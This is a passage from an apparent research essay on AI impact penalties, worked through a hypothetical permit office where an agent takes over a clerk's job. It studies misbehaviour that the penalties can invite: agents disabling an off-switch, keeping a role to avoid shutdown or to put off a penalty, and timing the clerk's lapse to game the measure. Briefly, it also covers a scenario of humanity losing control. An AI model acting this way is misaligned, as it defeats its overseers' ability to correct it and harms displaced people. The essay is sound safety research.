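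Krakovna argues that designers' aim of penalizing delayed effects conflicts with their aim of stopping agents from undoing their tasks. The stepwise baseline prevents this undoing by giving the agent no reason to undo anything, even when that would be a useful correction. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend going back to a baseline that runs from the start and relying on the task reward to stop the agent from undoing its task. For instance, the agent could earn a point for every step at which the rescued vase is intact, instead of a single reward for the rescue.

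Lindner and colleagues have three objections to this. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also make it ignore the harm the finished task does. Many tasks have no single end point and give reward along the way. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after the job is done has a reason to avoid being switched off. The permit agent already receives reward in this way, so it has some interest in preventing the director from taking the role away.

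As Vika mentions, the stepwise baseline also has the practical advantage that a designer can compute it from the previous state alone, without knowing the earlier history or how much time has passed. Standard learning methods rely on this property, called the Markov property. But it also means that two offices in the same condition get the same baseline whatever their histories. From month 4, the penalty can't distinguish an office whose clerk lost competence because of the agent from one that never had a competent clerk.

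### An agent that ties its own hands

Armstrong also objected that the stepwise baseline is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that an agent may want to prevent its later self from doing certain things, even things it doesn't intend to do. In his example, a robot on a grid gains by making itself unable to go south for a while. The penalty is based on attainable utility, which depends on how well the robot could pursue other goals if it tried. Walking past a button it could press changes how well it could pursue the goal of pressing it, so the robot is penalized. If it temporarily can't reach the button, it can move around without that penalty.

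In a follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), Stuart Armstrong attributes the inconsistency to the penalty's calculation of the best the agent could do, which the agent can alter by limiting itself. He rejects the explanation that the inconsistency arises because the baseline moves at every step. The starting-state and inaction baselines have the same fault when designers combine them with attainable utility, while a penalty without such a calculation is more or less consistent. He notes, however, that an agent could get a similar result by putting itself in a state where the unwanted action has no effect. Whether that counts as restricting its choices or as changing the world is partly a matter of description.

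The permit office's measure is a list of options that the designer wrote down, and the relevant one concerns what the clerk can do, not what the agent could achieve. So the agent gains nothing by limiting itself, and its preferences about the lapse don't change over time. In month 1 it expects a single penalty in month 3, and it gets one. Its plan throughout is to let the clerk lapse once and then ignore the matter.

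### When doing nothing means a crash

All of this assumes that doing nothing is a reasonable standard of comparison, which is usually true for a cleaning robot. But Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing is disastrous for an agent in continuous control of something, such as a car on a highway. They consider this problem worst for the stepwise baseline, which compares the agent's action at every step of the drive with letting go of the controls. The inaction baseline has the same problem in their example of an agent that takes over a car that is already moving. Only a baseline in which the human keeps driving would avoid this, and the definition of doing nothing doesn't provide one.

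When doing nothing would cause a disaster, the penalty misses smaller harms that the disaster would also have caused. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, it gets no penalty, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash.

The permit office reaches this condition in month 4. Suppose that the designer adds the option "the bakery can open this year" to the list, and that the agent wrongly refuses the bakery's permit. If this happens in month 2, the clerk decides that month's applications in the baseline and would have granted the permit. The refusal therefore closes an option that was open, and the agent receives a penalty. If it happens in month 5, the agent has already made the clerk unable to do the work, so its decisions are compared with a baseline in which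 nobody decides anything. The bakery has no permit in that baseline either, so the penalty for the wrongful refusal is zero.

If the measure counts gains as well as losses, every permit that the agent grants after month 3 adds to the penalty, because the baseline is an office that grants none. The agent could reduce the penalty to zero by stopping work, just when stopping would do the office the most harm. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which presents a set of test environments for side effects, warns that the stepwise baseline may push agents towards inaction "precisely when safety demands that they act".

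One fix is to replace "doing nothing" with something safer. Krakovna and colleagues mention a baseline in which the car follows the road, though they think such a baseline is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues consider a policy that experts know to be safe, but designing one takes time and isn't always possible. In the comments on Vika's post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" agent and using its behavior as the baseline, to represent what would normally happen.

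Any of these would probably fix the bakery's problem. In the office, the safer baseline might be a simple program that decides applications by a checklist. It would grant the bakery its permit in month 5, so the agent's wrongful refusal would count again. But as the designer makes the machine in the baseline safer, the baseline needs the clerk less. The program would also be deciding applications in month 3, so the clerk would have a third idle month in the baseline too. The real office and the baseline would then match, and even the 0.25β would be gone.

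Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a reference point that does include a person: an agent that always hands the decision to a human. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes it as a reference for judging how well an agent performs, which is different from measuring its impact. If it were applied to the office from the first day, the clerk would decide every month and stay in practice. If it were applied afresh at each step, it would fail in month 4 like the others, because it would pass the applications to someone who can no longer decide them.

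### The second request

The starting-state baseline stays fixed for the whole year, so it appeared to avoid this absorption. But it is the world as it was when the agent was deployed, so each new deployment has a new baseline.

Suppose the director is satisfied after the first 12 months and asks the agent to continue for another 12. When the second year begins, nine months have passed since the clerk was last competent, so the starting-state baseline is an office without a competent clerk. In the inaction baseline, the agent does nothing from month 13 onward, nobody decides the applications, and the clerk is still not competent. The stepwise baseline also gives a penalty of zero. The agent therefore earns 12 points in the second year with no penalty, whichever baseline the designer picked.

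Over the two years, the penalty with the starting-state or inaction baseline is 2.5β. With a single request for 24 months, the agent's penalty would have been 5.5β. The clerk's situation is the same every day either way, so the 3β difference comes entirely from the director asking twice. Shorter assignments reduce the total further.

| How the director divides 24 months | Penalty with the starting-state or inaction baseline | Penalty with the stepwise baseline |
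|---|---|---|
| One assignment of 24 months | 5.5β | 0.25β |
| Two of 12 months | 2.5β | 0.25β |
| Four of 6 months | β | 0.25β |
| Eight of 3 months | 0.25β | 0.25β |
| Twenty-four of 1 month | 0.25β | 0.25β |

With monthly renewals, the two earlier baselines effectively become stepwise baselines, which removes nearly all of the penalty. The director may not be trying to avoid the penalty, since short, renewable contracts are an ordinary way to be cautious about a new system. A software update could have the same effect if the designer treats each new version as a new deployment.

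Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method assumes that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place, and the later task starts from whatever state the earlier one left. They simplify by considering only two tasks, the current one and an unknown future one. So during the first year, their method could give the agent a reason to preserve the clerk's competence for later. When the later task arrives, it becomes the current one, and the default course of action starts from the office as it now is. If the agent failed to preserve the clerk's competence the first time, the method no longer counts that competence as something that can be lost.

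The second request is also more likely than the first. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who repeatedly chooses how much work to pass to an AI. The person's skill grows with practice and fades without it. Their reliance on the AI rises when the AI performs better than they do and falls when it performs worse. If θ is the person's skill and θₐ the AI's, both between 0 and 1, reliance moves in the direction of

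(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²

which is the person's expected error minus the AI's. Take a clerk with skill 0.8 and an AI with skill 0.7. The errors are 0.04 and 0.09, the clerk is better, and reliance should fall. Now suppose that a year without practice has reduced the clerk's skill to 0.5. The clerk's error is 0.25, the AI's is still 0.09, and reliance should rise, although the AI has not improved at all.

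In the model, this feedback produces two stable outcomes. People end up either with high skill and little reliance or with low skill and full reliance, and a small difference at the start can decide which. If the share of delegated work is fixed instead, skill has only one stable level. Huang and Vishnoi also show that delegation can improve results at first but eventually make them worse than they would be without AI, and that a better AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely. They present the model as qualitative and did not calibrate it to real people. It also describes people who choose how much to rely on AI, whereas the clerk has no say. But a director who compares the clerk with the AI at the end of the year makes much the same comparison, and would find that the AI does better partly because of the first assignment.

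Suppose that the director instead decides, after the first year, that a person should be able to do this job, and asks the agent to retrain the clerk in month 13 and then leave the applications to them. If the measure counts only losses, the agent incurs no penalty for this. If it counts every change, the agent's penalty is 3β under the starting-state baseline, because that baseline has a lapsed clerk for the second year, so a competent one is a deviation in each of the 12 months. The inaction baseline gives the same penalty, which is more than the 2.5β that the agent incurred for the takeover.

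## What the penalty measures, and whether it notices who does the job

Every penalty for the clerk's lapse, whether 0.25β or 2.5β for the year, comes from one line, "the clerk can decide applications alone", in a list the designer wrote by hand. The measures researchers have proposed instead derive the losses from a model of the agent's surroundings, so nobody has to think of the clerk beforehand. Whether those losses include the lapse depends on what the model describes and whose losses the measure adds up.

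### Reachable states, attainable goals and future tasks

Relative reachability is about the states that the agent could still bring about. Krakovna and colleagues start with the reachability of a state y from a state x, written R(x; y). If the agent needs N steps to get from x to y by the quickest route, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1, then R(x; y) is γᴺ. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all the states in the set S:

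d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Because of the maximum with zero, a state that has become easier to reach doesn't cancel out one that has become harder to reach.

Attainable utility uses goals instead of states. Each of m goals is a reward function of its own, and Vᵢ(s) is the most reward that the agent could collect from state s if it pursued only goal i. The deviation is

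d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/m) · Σᵢ |Vᵢ(s′ₜ) − Vᵢ(sₜ)|

This version counts gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue a set of goals. For each goal, Turner and colleagues' original formula compares taking an action with doing nothing, and then it rescales the total. The goals don't have to resemble anything people want. In their grid worlds, as few as five random goals were enough to make the agent cautious. Their explanation is that an agent that becomes less able to pursue one goal usually becomes less able to pursue many others.

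The third measure is the future-task bonus from the 2020 paper, in which Krakovna and colleagues have the agent imagine at each step, with probability 1 − γ, that its current job ends and a new one begins. When nothing is left to chance, the bonus is

β · D · Σᵢ F(i) · γ^max(nᵢ, n′ᵢ)

F(i) is the probability of future task i, nᵢ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from the current state, and n′ᵢ is the number it would need from the baseline state. D is 1 if the current job has ended and 1 − γ otherwise. Since the formula uses the larger of nᵢ and n′ᵢ, the agent gains nothing by making a task easier than it would have been by default. A task that is impossible in the baseline adds nothing to the bonus, whatever the agent does. Krakovna and colleagues show that in this case the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

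All of these formulas measure the agent's own abilities. The agent takes the N steps, collects the reward Vᵢ and completes the future task. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes the attainable utility penalty as a penalty on the agent for changing "its ability to complete a range of auxiliary tasks". Other people are part of the environment, like the conveyor belt in the sushi restaurant, and affect the result only if they change what the agent can bring about.

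A competent clerk makes very little difference to an agent that can do the clerk's job. Suppose the future task is to decide next year's applications. The agent would need the same number of steps with or without a competent clerk. If the formula instead counted the steps the clerk would need, the task would become impossible once the clerk's competence lapsed.

### When the record shows only that applications were decided

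These measures compare states, and a state contains only what the designer's description of the office includes. Suppose the description includes only whether this month's applications have a decision. The agent now makes those decisions, whereas the clerk made them in the starting state and still makes them in the inaction baseline. The applications have a decision in all three cases, so the measured deviation is zero.

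The stepwise baseline also matches the real office for the first three months. From month 4, nobody in the baseline makes decisions, so the two descriptions differ. But applicants get decisions in the real office and not in the baseline, so a measure that counts only losses still gives zero.

This is how the penalty can miss displacement before its weight or baseline makes any difference. Describing the office by its decisions isn't obviously a bad choice. Applicants mostly want an answer, and an office that reports how many decisions it issues already describes itself this way. If people valued nothing about the clerk's work except the decisions, zero would be the right penalty.

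The same description causes trouble when the agent stops. Suppose it decides applications for eight months and then stops. The clerk has lapsed by then, so nobody decides applications from month 9 to month 12. In the inaction baseline the clerk decides them, so if "applicants get a decision" is one of four options, the agent incurs a penalty of 0.25β in each of those months, or β in total. It would have incurred no penalty if it had stopped after two months, because the clerk would have picked up the work, or if it had continued all year. The agent therefore incurs no penalty for making itself indispensable unless it later stops.

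An agent that wants to leave can avoid this by retraining the clerk first. The clerk's skill then matters to the agent as a way to keep decisions coming, but only when the agent is about to leave.

The table gives the year's penalty under the inaction baseline for three possible descriptions. For each, the designer records one fact about the permits, which stands for one of four equally weighted options.

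| What the description records | Agent decides all year | Agent stops after month 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether applicants get a decision | 0 | β |
| Whether a person makes the decision | 3β | 3β |
| Whether the clerk could decide alone | 2.5β | 2.5β |

If the penalty records who makes the decision, it starts in month 1, when the clerk has stopped work but lost no skill, so it penalizes exactly what the director asked for. Recording the clerk's competence instead means that the agent incurs no penalty in the first two months and is later penalized only for what the clerk can no longer do.

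Competence is also harder to record than a decision or a signature. An idle clerk who could still do the work and one who couldn't look the same in the files until somebody hands them an application. This matters more when software builds the description. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) mentions a later version of attainable utility with a single auxiliary goal, which its designers computed with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress what the agent observes. This version avoided side effects well in a complex game environment. But a network that compressed an office's files could not represent a skill that nobody had used for months.

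### When the record includes the clerk's competence

Suppose the description does include the clerk's competence, along with many other yes-or-no entries. If the lapse is permanent, the agent can never again reach a state with a competent clerk. Half of all states have a competent clerk, so the relative reachability deviation is 1/2, twice the figure from the four-option list.

The deviation of one half doesn't depend on how important the clerk is. Every state has the same weight, 1/|S|, so permanently losing any yes-or-no entry makes half of the states unreachable, whether the entry records the clerk's competence, an intact form or a rubber stamp. The amount each loss adds also depends on the order of events. After k such losses, only one state in 2ᵏ is still reachable and the deviation is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. If the agent has already shredded three forms that the baseline still has, the lapse of the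 clerk's competence raises the deviation from 7/8 to 15/16, an increase of only 1/16.

Unreachability, the cruder measure that Krakovna and colleagues tested alongside relative reachability, has this problem in an extreme form because it reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change. In their Box environment, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and it can't restore the starting state whichever way it pushes. The short route leaves the box stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer one leaves it movable. With unreachability, the agent took the short route under all three baselines. With relative reachability or attainable utility, it took the longer one. Similarly, once an office agent with an unreachability penalty had shredded a single form, letting the clerk's role lapse would not increase its penalty.

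When the goals are random, the same lapse can have almost no effect on attainable utility. Suppose the agent could move at once to any state still open to it and stay there, and that each random goal assigns every state a value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The best of n open states is then worth n/(n + 1) on average. If there are four states and the lapse closes two, the average falls from 0.80 to 0.67. Twenty yes-or-no entries give about a million states. The lapse closes half of them, but the average falls by only about one millionth, because the remaining half million still include a nearly perfect state for almost any random goal. Real states aren't all equally easy to reach, so the example exaggerates, but it shows why a designer can't assume that random goals will protect the clerk.

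Turner and colleagues suspect that auxiliary goals somewhat related to the task would work better in complicated environments. They imagine training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using these earlier skills as auxiliary goals for a more ambitious job. For the penalty to count the clerk's role in the office, one of those earlier goals would have to depend on a competent clerk.

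Practical limits also bring back something like a list. Relative reachability compares every state with every other, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead. In their future-task experiments, they sampled ten possible tasks at a time. Even so, the exact calculation ran out of memory on a grid with three boxes and three coins. A small neural network could handle that grid, but the agent using it still caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no bonus. The network drew its ten tasks from a store of 100 states the agent had encountered. An agent that decides applications every month would rarely encounter a clerk at work, so most samples would probably contain no task that needs one. If one representative state in a thousand needed a competent clerk, the lapse would add 0.001β a month to the penalty.

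### Skills that can come back, and power that the agent gains

The discussion so far has assumed that the lapse is permanent. If the clerk can recover by taking a course, undiscounted reachability adds no penalty for the lapse, but discounted reachability still adds one for the delay.

Suppose the course takes three months and γ is 0.99, the value Krakovna and colleagues used in their experiments. If one step is a month, the reachability of a competent clerk falls from 1 to 0.99³, or 0.97, and the penalty on the four-option list is about 0.007β per step. If one step is a day, reachability falls to 0.99⁹⁰, or 0.40, and the penalty is about 0.15β per step, though the clerk has lost the same skill. The designer could make the figures consistent by adjusting γ to the length of a step, but they would still measure how long a course takes, which is only part of what it means to lose a profession.

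A measure that counts gains can also reflect the lapse in another way. While the clerk is competent, the agent can't leave applicants without an answer, because the clerk decides whenever the agent doesn't. After the lapse, the agent can halt the office by doing nothing. If halting the office is one of the auxiliary goals, the agent has become much better able to achieve it, and attainable utility counts this as a deviation. A measure that counts only losses would miss it. The deviation comes from the agent's new power over the office, and it would be the same if the clerk were a machine that had broken down.

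The handover itself produces no such gain. The director gave the agent authority over the applications before it acted, so the idle agent in the inaction or stepwise baseline has the same authority.

### Whether the measure has to know what matters

In the comments on Krakovna's post, several researchers debated whether such measures can work without built-in knowledge of what people care about, which they called semantic structure. Krakovna thought counting options was enough for Armstrong's example of a pedestrian and a pigeon, because hitting the pedestrian eliminates more options than startling the pigeon.

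Koen Holtman, who had worked on similar penalties for lost options, doubted that this would hold up in complex environments. He described a vehicle that must drive over one human, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. He questioned whether designers could reproduce people's very particular views about such choices by tuning constants in a count of lost options.

Turner replied that impact measures have two purposes, which are to stop a very capable AI from seizing power and to discourage ordinary damage such as broken vases. He thought that the first, if it had a clean solution, would not require semantic structure, but that the second eventually would, partly because people value things differently and partly because some effects are too far from the agent to reduce its own options. For example, an attainable utility penalty would never register vases that break on the other side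 of the planet.

The clerk's skill is like those vases, even though the clerk may sit in the next room. The agent doesn't need the skill for anything, so its loss barely affects what the agent can achieve. Under Turner's division, displacement is mostly ordinary damage, and he agreed that counting the agent's options isn't enough for that kind of damage.

Holtman also thought that a theory of power needs at least two players in its model, since he expected catastrophe to come from the interaction of power-seekers with different goals. Turner thought that a minimal design shouldn't have to account for other people's power directly, as long as the AI didn't gain much for itself. This disagreement matters when people ask AIs to take over their roles, because people can then lose a great deal without any one agent seizing anything. Turner's dissertation, two years later, opens with a scenario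 of this sort, in which thousands of narrow systems that people can hardly uproot compete for human attention and resources until humanity has effectively lost control. He calls the details implausibly specific and doesn't present the scenario as an objection to his penalty, but a limit on each system's own gains would probably do little to prevent it.

Krakovna later clarified that she wanted to use as little semantic structure as possible but thought designers would probably need some. She hoped that agents could learn much of it by observing how people have arranged the world, and could then weight some states more than others. The 2018 paper also suggests learning the weights from human feedback.

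If a job is delegated to an AI agent, it matters when the agent observes the office and whom it asks. Before the handover, it would find a trained clerk with a pile of applications, which suggests that people thought the skill worth paying for. Afterwards, it would find an AI doing the work and the clerk in the archive, and might reasonably conclude that nobody minds. The director, who asked for the replacement, would probably give the clerk's competence a low weight, while the clerk would presumably give it a higher one. Holtman made a related point about a button that lets an owner register dislike: the signal is a single bit, but it reflects everything the owner knows and cares about. The clerk's concerns are not included in that signal.

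### Counting the clerk's prospects

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues criticize the earlier measures for considering only the agent's own future abilities. They reward the agent instead for the prospects of whoever acts after it. When the agent's job ends in state s′, it receives

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here r₁ is the agent's ordinary reward, V(s′) is the reward someone else can expect from state s′ onward, and P(V) is the probability that V describes that person correctly. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own reward and other people's expected reward, respectively. The variant closest to an impact penalty replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent then loses reward for making others worse off than they were at the start but gains nothing by making them better off.

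Under this variant, the clerk's lapse can lower the agent's score. Suppose the work returns to the clerk after the agent's 12 months, and the clerk values each month of deciding applications at 1 point. The clerk's prospects for the following year are then worth 12 points at the start and 0 after a lapse. With α₁ and γ equal to 1, an agent that decides every month earns 12 points and gets none for the clerk's prospects. If it lets the clerk decide one month in three, it earns 8 points plus 12α₂. It therefore keeps the clerk in practice if α₂ is above 1/3.

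But the result depends on the work coming back to the clerk. If the director plans to renew the agent's assignment indefinitely, the clerk has no prospects to lose, even on the first day, and the agent's reward is the same whether or not the clerk lapses. The result also depends on how the clerk feels about the work. If the clerk only wants the salary and the director keeps paying it, the lapse is no loss by this measure.

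The agent's reward reflects the clerk's prospects only when the agent's job ends. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that this can lead an agent to avoid finishing. They prove that it will finish if future rewards aren't discounted, every step lowers its total reward, and finishing is possible. The proof doesn't cover the permit agent, which earns a point every month and can put off the loss by keeping the role.

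Another version, for agents that act at the same time, adds a share of other people's rewards at every step. It would count the takeover from month 1, before the clerk loses any skill, because each application the agent decides is one the clerk doesn't. With α₁ equal to 1, the agent would leave the work to the clerk if α₂ were above 1 and take it over if α₂ were below 1.

The experiment with this version has the same pattern. Two agents each have to make a box in a workshop with only one key. When α₂ was below about 0.011, the first agent left with the key, scoring −24 while the second scored −123. When α₂ was between 0.011 and 1, the first agent gave up one extra point to return the key, and the second agent's score improved to −33. Above 1, the first agent stood aside and let the other go first. Each threshold is the value of α₂ at which the second agent's weighted gain equals the first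 agent's loss. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by one point and raises the second's by 90, so it is worthwhile when α₂ exceeds 1/90.

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) describes an earlier method, in which an agent estimates another agent's reward by imagining that they have swapped places. With this method, the permit agent would probably count an idle clerk as badly off, whatever the clerk thought, because the permit agent is itself rewarded for deciding applications. The paper presents the method as complementary to impact penalties.

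Recent work measures people's power directly. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) gives algorithms for computing such a measure, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* develops the theory further. A person's power depends on how many possible goals they could attain and how reliably. Someone who can choose with certainty among k outcomes has log₂ k bits of power. The objective then combines people in a way that gives extra protection to those with the least. In one version (with the parameter for this protection, ξ, set to 1), people who have k₁, k₂, … certain outcomes have a combined power of

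−log₂(1/k₁ + 1/k₂ + …)

Suppose the clerk has four certain outcomes and the director has eight, so the sum in brackets is 3/8. If the lapse takes away one of the clerk's four, the clerk's share rises from 1/4 to 1/3. To bring the sum back to 3/8, the director's share would have to fall to 1/24. The takeover would therefore have to triple the director's outcomes, from 8 to 24, to make up for the clerk's loss. So this objective does count the effect of a requested takeover on the clerk, and the director's wishes alone don't decide the result.

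The penalty captures some losses less well than others. The calculation includes the AI's help, so if the clerk's only goal is for the bakery to get its permit, and the AI would grant it, the clerk has lost nothing by this measure. The penalty also depends on how many goals a person can attain, not which ones. A clerk who forgets how to decide permits but learns to run the archive may have as much power as before. Relative reachability would still count the forgotten skill, because gains don't cancel losses under that measure.

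An appendix to the 2026 paper suggests making the AI assume some chance of its own failure at each step, so that it avoids making people too dependent on it. Suppose this chance is 2% a month and a failed AI never recovers. The probability that the AI is still working after a year is then only 0.78. If the clerk's competence has lapsed, the director has no one else to rely on, whereas a competent clerk in reserve would keep decisions going if the AI failed. Under this assumption, the lapse reduces the director's power as well as the clerk's.

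An AI with this objective has no separate task reward. It follows instructions because people can attain more goals if the AI does what they ask. In one of the paper's toy models, where the person makes mistakes 10% of the time, the AI asks for confirmation once and then obeys. An AI like this might therefore ask the director to confirm the request, then carry it out if the gain to the director's power was large enough. The paper's results are proofs and hypotheses about small models, and nobody has yet shown how such an AI would behave in an organisation.

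The paper also mentions using human power as a limit on an AI that otherwise serves its principal. The AI could take only actions that are not expected to reduce people's combined power in the long run. With the figures above, it could take over the permits if that gave the director at least 24 certain outcomes, or if it made sure the clerk stayed in practice.

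## How the weight is set so that the task gets done

Even if the deviation measure counts the clerk's lapse, the agent will let it happen whenever the task reward exceeds the penalty. That depends on the weight β, which designers usually set by checking that the agent still does its task.

The effect of a weight depends on the size of the task reward. Turner and colleagues show that multiplying the reward and the weight by the same factor leaves the agent's best policy unchanged. If the director gave 10 points for a month of decisions instead of 1, the agent would need ten times the weight to treat the clerk in the same way. Lindner and colleagues add that the weight often has to convert units as well. In the office, it converts closed options into permit decisions, and the designer can't work out the right rate from the office itself.

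### Refusal, takeover and a rota

The agent could refuse the job, take it over completely, or share it with the clerk, who would make the decisions every third month.

| What the agent does | Clerk at the end of the year | Total with the inaction baseline | Total with the stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Competent | 0 | 0 |
| Decides every month | Lapsed since month 3 | 12 − 2.5β | 12 − 0.25β |
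| Leaves every third month to the clerk | Competent | 8 | 8 |

Full takeover beats the rota when β is below 1.6 under the inaction baseline, or below 16 under the stepwise baseline. Refusal is never the best of the three, because the rota earns 8 points at any weight. So with a penalty heavy enough to protect the clerk, the director could still get eight months of work from the agent. But the director asked for 12 and may not regard eight as the same task.

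The stepwise threshold also rises with the length of the assignment. Full takeover earns 4 points a year more than the rota, while the penalty for the lapse is 0.25β and applies only once. For a ten-year assignment, β would have to reach 160 before the rota scored higher. Under the inaction baseline, the penalty grows along with the reward, and the ten-year threshold is about 1.4.

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted designers to cap the task reward at a level the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, so that the AI could never accept a large penalty in exchange for an even larger gain. If the director capped the reward at 8 points a year, the rota would earn all of it and a full takeover would add only the penalty. But a director who wants the AI to decide every application has no reason to set the cap at 8, and a cap of 12 would change nothing.

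The agent can also mix these policies. Under the inaction baseline, it could leave months 3, 6 and 9 to the clerk and decide the last three months itself. It would earn 9 points, and the clerk would lapse in month 12, for a penalty of only 0.25β. This is the best policy for any β between 4/3 and 4. The agent keeps the clerk in practice for most of the year, then lets the clerk's skill lapse just before the assignment ends, because the penalty stops when the assignment does. The clerk is still competent at the end of the year only if β is above 4.

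### The highest weight at which the agent still finishes

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues wanted a weight high enough to stop an agent from breaking a vase in its way, but low enough to let it break eggs when the task requires it. In the permit office, the agent gains 4 points out of 12 by letting the clerk's role lapse. That is much more than it would lose by going around a vase, so a designer who followed this advice would probably choose a weight that lets the role lapse, just as it lets the eggs be broken.

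The eight weights from their grid search would give these results in the office:

| Weight β | Best policy with the inaction baseline | Best policy with the stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3 or 1 | Full takeover | Full takeover |
| 3 | Clerk decides in months 3, 6 and 9, then lapses in month 12 | Full takeover |
| 10 | Rota | Full takeover |
| 30, 100 or 300 | Rota | Rota |

Which weight the designer keeps depends on what the hidden performance score rewards, since the search tries to maximize that score. If the score only rewards doing what the director asked, full takeover scores highest and the designer keeps a low weight. If it deducts enough for the clerk's lapse in competence, the designer keeps a high one. The search can't determine whether the clerk's competence matters, because whoever writes the score has to decide that before the search begins.

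In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues instead choose the highest weight that still lets the agent complete its current task, which doesn't require a hidden score. They tried eight values from 0.3 to 1,000. Agents that calculated the future-task bonus exactly had to earn the full task reward, and agents that approximated the bonus with a neural network had to earn at least 90% of that reward.

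The rule suits their grid worlds because a careful agent can usually earn the full reward too, for example by walking around the vase to reach the goal. Their Soko-coin environments are closer to delegation. The agent has to collect every coin, and a coin disappears when collected, so the task destroys something that a future task might need. Boxes stand in the way, and the agent can push them into positions from which it can't recover them. In the version with two boxes, the agent with the exact bonus collected all the coins without stranding a box. The rule for choosing the weight guaranteed that it would collect every coin, because the designers would have rejected any weight that made it leave one behind.

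In the permit office, the rule lets the agent trade the clerk's competence for reward. The full reward is 12 points, and only a full takeover earns it. Under the inaction baseline, the highest acceptable weight on the list is 1, since at 3 the agent earns only 9 points. That also falls short of the looser 90% standard, which requires 10.8 points. Under the stepwise baseline, the highest acceptable weight is 10. In both cases, the strongest penalty the rule allows is 2.5 points for the year, which doesn't protect the clerk because the agent still takes over the whole job.

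This seems a reasonable way to choose a weight if one thinks of the task as fixed and the penalty as a way to prevent carelessness. It works badly when the harm comes from doing the whole task, because any weight that prevented the harm would be judged too high.

### Why an agent with λ above 1 never reaches its goal

Turner and colleagues' experiments show most directly that the penalty applies to the assigned task itself. They write the weight as λ and divide the penalty by a scaling term, the total the agent could achieve on its auxiliary goals if it did nothing. In most of their grid worlds, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, which also ends the episode.

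Once the episode has ended, the agent can't pursue any of its auxiliary goals, so its ability to achieve each of them drops to zero. The penalty for that last step is therefore everything that it could have achieved by doing nothing. This is the same quantity as the scaling term, and dividing one by the other gives exactly 1. The total reward for reaching the goal is

1 − λ

With the default λ of 0.67, the agent keeps a third of a point for completing the task its designers set. If λ is above 1, finishing would lower its score, so it never finishes. The result holds for any set of randomly generated goals, because the scaling cancels out their size.

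This is partly due to how the environments work. In the grid world, reaching the goal square harms nothing, and the loss arises only because the episode stops there. But the formula contains no hidden exemption for the task. If it did, the agent would finish at any weight, and at some weights it doesn't.

Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent behaves effectively, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough. This advice can fail in their own off-switch test, where the agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so it should leave its task unfinished. The versions without forecasts or with the starting-state baseline left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, so a designer who lowered λ until those agents reached the goal would have chosen agents that disable their off-switch. The full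 version, which uses forecasts and the stepwise baseline, left the switch alone at the default weight.

They also loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how far the task reward might be wrong. An explicit request probably makes the designer expect less error. If the director has said in writing that the AI should decide the permits, the designer has good evidence that a reward for deciding permits is right, and so has a reason to choose a smaller weight. The request is no evidence about what should happen to the clerk's competence, but the same weight covers both that and the permits.

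### When there is no safe setting

Armstrong and Levinstein describe the obvious way to set the weight, which is to start with one so large that the AI does nothing and reduce it little by little until the AI does something useful. They think this is unsafe because nobody knows how fast to reduce it. After a million steps in which the AI does nothing, the next step might skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one. Lindner and colleagues note that any procedure that lowers the weight by a fixed amount can make this jump every time, and that the usual methods of tuning such settings have the same problem.

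The permit office has a jump of this kind if the designer makes the fourth option "a person makes the decision" instead of "the clerk can decide applications alone". Under the inaction baseline, the agent then incurs a penalty of 0.25β each month it decides, so each month is worth 1 − 0.25β. At a weight of 3.9, that value is slightly positive and the agent takes every month. At 4.1, it is slightly negative and the agent refuses the job. No weight produces a rota, because the measure gives the agent no credit for keeping the clerk in practice. This is the 1 − λ result with the takeover in place of the goal square.

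Armstrong and Levinstein's more serious worry is that the safe range may not exist. People who see that the AI has done something may report and comment on it, which might affect economic policy or the whole later development of AI. An AI that can foresee this may have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact. For example, a public takeover of permit decisions would be hard to hide from neighbouring offices, whose directors might then want the same.

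Lindner and colleagues give an example in which no penalty weight works, because the penalty measures the wrong thing. An AI that runs a chemical plant earns reward for production and loses reward for the mass of waste the plant releases. Some reactions produce harmless waste and others toxic waste, but the penalty depends only on the mass. With a high weight, the AI leaves the plant idle, and with a lower one it may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste.

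The designer can choose the weight λ less arbitrarily by deciding how much deviation is acceptable and then finding the policy that earns the most task reward within that limit. In optimization theory, this problem often has the same solution as maximizing task reward minus a penalty with a particular weight. That weight is called a Lagrange multiplier.

In the permit office, this would mean deciding how many months without a competent clerk are acceptable. Under the inaction baseline, the options are:

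| Months the clerk decides | Task reward | Months with the clerk lapsed | Weights at which the agent chooses this |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 10 | Below 4/3 |
| Month 3 | 11 | 7 | None, except a tie at 4/3 |
| Months 3 and 6 | 10 | 4 | None, except a tie at 4/3 |
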